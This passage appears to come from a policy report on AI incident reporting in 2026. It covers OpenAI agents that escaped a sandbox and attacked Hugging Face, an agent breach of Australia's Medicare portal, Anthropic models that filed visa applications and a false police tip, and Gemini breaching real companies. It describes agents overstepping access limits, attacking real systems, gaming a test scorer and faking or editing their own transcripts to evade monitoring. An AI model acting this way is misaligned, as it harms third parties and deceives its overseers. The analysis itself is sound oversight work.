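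It is much less clear when OpenAI told American authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article gives no dates. OpenAI's technical report times many of the agents' actions to the minute. Its account of the initial response names a security firm, outside researchers, Hugging Face and the developer of Artifactory, but no government body.

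California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) takes the remark from Politico. The article does not make clear who contacted whom, or whether "the start" means the attack, Hugging Face's announcement or OpenAI's.

OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission about a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The report therefore does not show when the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack.

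On 16 July the FBI had Hugging Face's report and OpenAI had the agents' logs, but no arrangement required anyone to compare them. Gomez and colleagues had warned of this situation, in which nobody can see both the source of a danger and its result. Hugging Face's evidence contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If its investigators noticed the address early, knowing whom to call might have helped the two companies make the connection several days sooner.

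### The definition, clause by clause

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a California Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this attack was reportable, because one of the law's four clauses depends on how the model behaved towards its developer.

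The other three clauses clearly do not apply. Although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a while, the clauses on loss of control and on a model's weights apply only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was. The harm also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The remaining clause, on deception, has three conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the legal research group LawAI.

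The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, since the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence now comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that agents had researched ways to fake, edit and delete their own transcripts because they expected the test's automatic scorer to read them. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined, agents had managed to make one command look like another, though always on a small scale. A developer reads the same transcripts to learn what its agents did, so it makes little difference if the agents meant to fool the scorer and not OpenAI's security staff.

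Under SB 53, the deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than the one KQED's article describes, which covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not forged transcripts or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, and that seems right.

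The last condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability increase risk somewhat, and that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. It would be awkward for the company to also maintain that the incident revealed nothing about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could still argue that the risk came from the agents' skill at hacking and their ability to cooperate, and that a few disguised commands added little. This is probably the best argument for Snow's conclusion.

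In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino and colleagues conclude that the incident "likely falls below" the state thresholds, whereas Arnold and Llerena find the answer unclear. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Arnold and Llerena also think that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Snow's answer was reasonable given what was public on 10 August, but "unclear" is the better description since the findings on forged transcripts came out 16 days later.

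The order of events illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that incident reports are supposed to produce the information that the definition requires before a report is due. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ran out on 4 August, three weeks before outsiders published any evidence of deception. OpenAI had the transcripts and could have looked for that evidence itself. But the company decides for itself whether an incident meets the definition, and if it decides not to report, officials may never see the basis for that decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

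### Whether a report would have helped

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have changed very little in July. The report the law requires would have been due two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. According to Arnold and Llerena, the report would have had to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

A lower reporting threshold, covering any escape from a developer's controls whether or not anyone was hurt, could have mattered more. The internal team noticed the forbidden internet access around 26 May, so with a 15-day deadline a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. If the 15 days had been counted only from 5 July, when responders opened the security incident, the report would have been due on 20 July, too late to help. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, it would have been due by the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the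 agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

Notifying an office that cannot order a halt would not have stopped the agents. The benefit would more likely have come from inside OpenAI, because filing a report would have required someone to write down what the team saw in May and show it to a person with authority. OpenAI now admits that the leaders who dealt with the July outage lacked this information.

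Arnold and Llerena would have the law cover loss of control even when it causes no harm. They also suggest that events like this one may allow more relaxed deadlines, with a simple notice first and a full report later. The short first notice is sensible, but they wrote before OpenAI published its full timeline, and a relaxed deadline looks less safe now. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

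### The other arrangements in force

Neither CAISI's testing agreement with OpenAI nor Executive Order 14409 has a known incident trigger, so the attack did not activate either one. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the order's framework for access before release might not have covered it. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the order to models that companies use only internally. The New York and Illinois laws share California's definition, so the result would have been the same under either.

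It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice in full, and the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the event much better than SB 53 does. If the five days ran from 20 July, a report was due by 25 July. But the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins only once a developer has placed a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI had not released the main model. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already selling a version of that model. One of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could answer that these were test configurations with reduced safeguards, not the product it sells. Nobody could have enforced the duty in July anyway, because the Commission's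 AI Office started enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

OpenAI also had its own plan, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either of the usual categories, safety incidents and security incidents, so responders in July repaired a damaged server without establishing why a model had damaged it. OpenAI is now adding triggers for misbehaviour such as agents coordinating without permission, and will specify who may pause a system and who approves restarting it. The new protocol also covers notices to "affected parties", but OpenAI's description of it does not mention governments.

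### What took the place of an agreed response

Hugging Face used AI models to help work out what thousands of automated actions had done to its systems. It first tried leading commercial models from providers it did not name, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face says it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so the delay seems to have been short. It might have been much longer without a capable open model.

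The developers could have agreed on this kind of access in advance. OpenAI already had a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Covino and colleagues want the federal government to arrange such access beforehand for its agencies and contractors and for operators of critical infrastructure, but Hugging Face might not have qualified as any of these either.

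The public and many officials learned about the attack mainly from what the two companies chose to publish. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and disclosed that agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. Its later review found more cases, including a breach in Australia.

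Voluntary disclosure was fairly quick and eventually very detailed, but officials were still asking for basic facts. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, and their attorneys general apparently still had a central fact wrong. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says in its summary of their case that OpenAI released an experimental model in July, but the company says it never released the model.

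### The outside investigation and its terms

OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Much of this activity was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, because many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly.

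These findings are the best independent evidence about the agents, but they do not cover the company's response. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the break-in to its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The investigators could freely describe the terms of their access, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

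Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when. The researchers write that OpenAI was forthcoming and invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and that the arrangement sets a strong precedent. They also disclose that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting.

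Without OpenAI's consent there would have been no outside investigation in August, and the evidence on forged transcripts might never have come out. But the investigation excluded the questions that an advance response agreement depends on, such as why the observation in May did not reach the right people and who decided to let the tests continue. OpenAI's own account is the only source on these questions. It is fairly candid, but nobody independent has checked it. An advance agreement could have set the scope of an investigation before the company knew which questions would embarrass it.

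### Who ordered the halts

In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. When a model broke into another company in July, by OpenAI's account its own staff made every decision to stop. They fully blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July they had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. They missed one copy, which they found and shut down on 29 July.

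OpenAI later went further. It said in its August statement that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also required monitors to read the written reasoning of its Astra models whenever they used tools, saying that these models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". Astra was its next major release, so the pause presumably affected it.

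The pause is evidence against the view that AI companies never stop costly work without an order. It would be stronger evidence for advance agreements if a written threshold had caused it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, contains such thresholds. But the August statement gives the attack and Astra's capabilities as reasons for the stricter safeguards, and does not say that Astra had reached a threshold. KQED also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI and three competitors had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. OpenAI may have paused because what its agents did alarmed it, and might have done so without any framework.

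OpenAI's new rule for alerts is closer to an agreement that could hold. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The staff on call on 27 June let the test continue because they found no reason to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to justify continuing. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is optimistic because OpenAI tuned those monitors with hindsight.

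### Calls for a stronger law, and a lawsuit

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders publicly called for strengthening SB 53, according to Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the audits at least would have given outsiders a reason to look at OpenAI's practices before July. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The company, the law's author and the governor's office all accepted in principle that the law could be strengthened, but there was still no new threshold to apply.

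Attorney General Bonta also had a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed in 2025 as a condition of letting the company restructure as a for-profit. Shopifreaks describes it as binding, unlike most such memoranda. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. In July, OpenAI regularly briefed a committee of this kind, its Safety and Security Committee, on the new controls, so the memorandum seems to have secured some oversight within the company. But the warnings of May and June still did not reach people who would act on them, and a committee that reviews models one by one could easily overlook a prototype that nobody planned to release.

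Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the complaint relies on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about this and other incidents.

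For OpenAI's side, the newspaper reports only what the company had said before the suit, that the attack was a warning shot and that it was strengthening its safeguards. The technical report suggests a possible defence, that OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. But OpenAI did not need to know the particular flaws to foresee an escape, because agents had reached the internet through the same service in May and taken it over in June. OpenAI restarted the tests a day after finishing its repairs. The leaders in charge had not heard about the message board, which may make them less blameworthy as individuals but supports the state's claim that oversight was poor.

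The lawsuit may also discourage companies from disclosing their mistakes in the next emergency. OpenAI published its own mistakes in August, and in November a state sued it over the same events. Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that companies that disclose will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, as long as reporting is voluntary. California could have reduced this problem with a reporting duty that covered the attack, because OpenAI's competitors would then also have had to disclose similar failures.

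## The Medicare portal breach and the notice sent to a public inbox

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier tests for other agents that had gone beyond their instructions. It found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June, which nobody in Australia had noticed. OpenAI had no known agreement with the Australian government about incidents, so the case gives a rough idea of how long a government waits to hear about one when the company decides when and how to report it.

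### From the breach to the prime minister's office

Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to research how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up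 totals from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public query page without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, which was mid-morning on Wednesday in San Francisco, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address the agency provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox only once a day. They missed the email on Thursday and found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

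On Monday 14 September, the agency's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and their head warned the agency's other technology executives. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, around 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and announced a taskforce.

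| Interval | Dates in Australia | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days | Mainly OpenAI |
| Detection to notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Notice to escalation | 10 to 19 September | 9 days (5 to reach ASD) | The government |
| Escalation to action | Repairs began by 14 September; taskforce announced 24 September | None for the repairs; 5 days for the taskforce | The government |

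The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days, or 90 percent, passed before OpenAI sent its email. That figure is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because Services Australia also failed to notice an intruder on its own server for 12 weeks. If the count starts on 12 August, when OpenAI certainly knew, the company accounts for 29 of 38 days, or about three quarters of the delay.

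The breach did little harm. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patients' records. But the flaw stayed open for about 12 weeks after the breach, and anyone else could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, compared with about two and a half years before AI (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). By that measure, even the 36 hours the notice sat in the inbox were too long, and OpenAI had already known of the flaw for four weeks.

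The government's nine-day delay mattered less for the portal than for the rest of the government, since technicians began repairing the portal before any minister knew. In that time, ASD could have been looking for the same weakness on other departments' websites and asking OpenAI where else its agents had been. On 24 September officials knew of three other sites that agents had visited, apparently without doing anything improper. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

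### An intrusion reported as a vulnerability

The email accurately described a "security vulnerability" in the portal, but readers had to reach the details to learn the more urgent news that OpenAI's own agent had already used the vulnerability to run commands on a government server. Services Australia handled the message like any tip from the public, which means first checking whether the flaw exists. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its analysts took up the case only on Monday night. They would probably have started on the first day if OpenAI had telephoned to say that its agent had broken in.

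HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing the Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security staff used AI to draft parts of the email, which people then reviewed and sent. Sending it to a public inbox did more harm than drafting it with AI, although the story about the drafting attracted attention.

The government also had to check the notice's contents. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* links to a later iTnews report whose headline states that the agent did access "credentials" through the portal. The notice came after four weeks of investigation, so a mistake in it is harder to excuse than one in an early notice.

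### What Australia had agreed with AI companies

Australia's National AI Plan had abandoned earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan created the AI Safety Institute as an adviser without statutory powers.

The plan also committed the government to "collaborative arrangements" with leading AI companies. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes these as a way to signal intent and build relationships, and says they are not legally binding. The first was the memorandum with Anthropic, which Computer Weekly dates to April 2026. In it, Anthropic agrees to work with the AI Safety Institute on safety, technical exchanges and emerging risks, but there is no clause on incidents. The department names no equivalent arrangement with OpenAI.

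A similar memorandum would not have obliged OpenAI to report anything, but it might have helped a little, because regular technical exchanges would have given OpenAI's staff the name of at least one official who understood the problem. The agreement with Anthropic provides no evidence either way. Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

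Services Australia already knew that it relied on other organisations to volunteer information about data breaches. Its breach plans, which date from 2022, acknowledge that it has no legal authority to make them share it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor recommended arrangements for faster notice. But the recommendation concerned breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers, and OpenAI's agent is not known to have taken any such identifiers.

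### The meeting on 1 September

OpenAI had access to senior levels of the Australian government. On 1 September, nine days before the email, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person. Marles did not learn of the breach at that meeting, although OpenAI's security team had documented it at least 20 days earlier.

It is unclear whether Altman knew. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when the inquiry asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that staff had thought of the breach "as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. This is plausible, because the staff who knew about the breach were looking for whoever ran the server and had no reason to think about a minister's schedule. If Altman did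 know, the company's preference for finishing its investigation first would still have been a reason to wait.

Leaders can pass on news of an incident at a meeting only if someone has the job of telling them about it beforehand. Meetings also depend on the leaders' schedules, so they may take place weeks after an incident. Once he knew, Marles could have alerted several agencies in an afternoon, but OpenAI had no procedure that connected its security team to the people who met him.

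### OpenAI's explanation and its new procedure

OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) also reported that Kwon would appear before the inquiry. On 6 October, he told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed approaching the affected organisations because "we wanted to understand more of the facts".

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. That was a lot to check, but the email was only five paragraphs long, and it is hard to see what in it took 29 days to establish.

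OpenAI had been much quicker in July, when it told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it traced the attack to them, mainly, perhaps, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. Nobody in Australia was looking for a breach, and Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email it "might not have been discovered". OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the email. Still, voluntary notice seems to be slowest when victims don't know about a breach and need the notice most.

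Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly and make sure several parts of a government are told. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI also began monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said this monitoring let the company alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

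That would be a large improvement on 83 days, if it lasts. But it is one case, by the company's own account, and it came in the week before a public hearing where OpenAI knew it would have to defend its record. Kwon himself said the company would support a reporting law because it would set "clear expectations".

### What the review's recommendations would shorten

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the taskforce's rapid review and announced that it would create a regulator for AI safety and legislate duties for frontier AI companies. It published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Several of the main recommendations are only that officials "consider" or "explore" a measure, so a lot depends on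 drafting that nobody has done yet.

A reporting deadline would shorten the time between detection and notice. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour (an AI system doing things its users did not intend) and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it came. The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline, and "misaligned behaviour" covers a breach that injured nobody, which most of California's definition does not.

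A deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, and it could discourage some companies from searching their old records. A legal limit also doesn't guarantee punctuality. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 that it reported at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. An internal audit in 2023 found that it was also missing the 30-day statutory limit for assessing breaches.

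The review also recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities may use disclosed information against the organisation that provided it. These could lead to earlier notice if lawyers are causing the delay. OpenAI gave a different reason for its delay, so it is uncertain whether they would have helped in this case. The protections look more valuable now that California has sued OpenAI over an attack the company had described in detail. They might also make companies more willing to search their records, since finding an old breach would carry less risk.

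A possible "failure to prevent" offence could partly have the opposite effect. It would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. The threat of prosecution should encourage companies to monitor their agents and so detect breaches sooner, but after a breach it also gives them a reason to consult lawyers before calling anyone. The two measures would have to fit together, for instance by protecting what a company writes in a prompt report but not the conduct it reports.

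Existing criminal law had little effect on this case. Albanese said in September that the government would consider referring the matter to the police. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

Whether a regulator would speed up detection depends on what its inspectors can see. The breach involved an experimental agent in an internal test, so checks on released products would have missed it. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee on AI wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Such evaluators could at least ask whether anyone was reading the agents' logs. For companies that train models abroad, as OpenAI did here, the committee suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes.

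Another recommendation, the one aimed most directly at the government's own delay, would clarify when agencies must report and escalate cyber incidents. It could remove most of the four days between the opening of the email and the report to ASD, and the further four before the prime minister's office heard. It would not have made anyone open the email sooner unless it also covered how often staff check their inboxes.

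The review also urges agencies to disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet, and the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a government-wide count of ageing systems. These measures may prevent breaches but do not make notice faster. The recommendation with the nearest deadline says that agencies responsible for national crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

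### A named contact on both sides

OpenAI's security team did not know whom to call, and Services Australia had no known contact at OpenAI to ring back. Each side needs a named contact. The government needs a desk staffed at all hours, with a list of everyone it must tell: the affected agency, ASD, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The company needs an incident manager who can prove that a message is genuine and is authorised to hand over logs, with deputies for when that person is asleep. OpenAI's email did offer a briefing and supporting evidence, but the offer sat in the inbox with the rest of the message.

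With such contacts, ASD could have heard on 10 September instead of 15 September, and the prime minister's office perhaps the same day instead of nine days later. Technicians might also have confirmed the flaw within hours by reviewing the evidence with an OpenAI engineer. The arrangement costs very little, though somebody has to test the contact numbers regularly because people change jobs.

Contacts alone would not have shortened the 83 days before the email, because a company that wants to finish its investigation first can delay a phone call as easily as an email. Staff who already know an official may be more willing to call before they have all the facts, but only a duty to report deals with a company that prefers to wait.

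### The planned law

The government had begun work on national AI standards before it knew of the breach. In July Albanese announced the standards and a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, with legislation expected in early 2027. The initial focus was data centres and AI training. National Cabinet, in which the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, later agreed to work on the laws together.

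The November announcement set out six planned duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated rules. Albanese said the standards would also mandate a proper mode of notification. That might settle which office companies should notify. The parliamentary committee's final report, which made 46 recommendations, then called for clear reporting deadlines and wider limited-use protection. Under the committee's proposal, regulators could not base penalties on information that companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise companies for what they found.

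By early December the government had not settled which companies the law would cover, what would count as an incident or how many hours "rapidly" means. It expected to announce more details by the end of the year and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that until parliament passes the law, the company still decides whether to disclose a breach by an AI agent.

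## Late-discovered incidents at Anthropic and Google, and a British government test

In Australia, some of the delay arose because OpenAI's security staff and the government did not know whom to contact. Anthropic and Google had better government contacts because both had testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic also gave its models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Even so, the authorities learned of some of their incidents months late.

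A long delay can come from late detection, when nobody has noticed the incident, or late notice, when the company knows but has not yet told the people affected or the authorities. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was late both in detecting the incident and in giving notice, and a reporting deadline would have dealt only with the late notice.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its models' tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the company looked first at cybersecurity tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. Anthropic then widened the review to milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways the company did not intend. Most of the incidents it published on 9 October came from this review, according to the company's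 report as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

The incidents at Anthropic included 20 applications for US visas. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. All 20 applications were incomplete, so the department processed none of them. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the department on Thursday 8 October.

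Reports differ on when the model filed the applications. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one application in May 2026 and the other 19 that August, and Hoefer gives the months in the same order. This second version is more likely, and it would mean that someone who read the May transcript promptly might have prevented the other 19. If PJ Media is right, 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

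The false tip is better documented. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website, claiming it recalled seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

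Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* quotes the police department's reply that the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was "unacceptable". The delay was closer to three months, mostly because Anthropic failed to detect the tip for 72 days. It then took another nine days to report it.

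Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal, which seems fair. But the police's spam filter kept the tip from investigators, not anything Anthropic did. It also meant nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to ask where the tip came from. The State Department's practice of setting aside incomplete forms may have had the same effect.

The nine-day wait is harder to excuse than its length suggests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and a new White House task force on 9 October, then published its report that evening. It seems to have held the notices until the report was nearly ready. Taking time to prepare a careful public report is sensible, but the police needed only the few facts about their own website. The wait did little damage, since Anthropic says it had already ended the test.

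Anthropic then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists other cases from the same report, including one where a model ran commands on a university's server. Anthropic withheld most of the affected organisations' names, some at their own request, so outsiders cannot check how long those organisations waited to be told about the incidents.

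### Google's breaches and the date nobody gave

Google's incidents happened in May, during a test run by Irregular, a security firm that several AI developers use. The test was supposed to be offline, but internet access was on by mistake, and the fictional company that Gemini had to attack shared its name with a real one. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. If so, anyone who read the transcripts in May would probably have found a fairly clear sign of the problem.

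Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. On 21 July, OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, which may well have led others to check their own tests. It is unclear whether anyone could have known sooner. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual activity before 23 July in the tests behind Anthropic's July incidents, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The letter repeats a question from August that Anthropic's reply had not addressed.

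Google publicly confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It argued that they had caused no damage and resembled a "bug bounty", in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks. The comparison also counts against Google because a company that offers a bounty invites hackers and expects them to report promptly, and these three companies had apparently not invited anyone.

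The response depended on when the three companies and the authorities heard about the incident, not on when the press did. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president for security, says that her team contacted the companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Google also notified authorities, but it doesn't give which ones or when. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* says that Irregular informed the affected organisations in July. If so, they may have heard within days of Google learning of the incident, and only the public waited until September. If they heard only when Google contacted them later, the notice could have been weeks late.

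### When the government runs the test

In the British case, the government body had the logs and could stop the test itself. In July, AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks built for hacking tests, to compare a new network with an existing one. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project.

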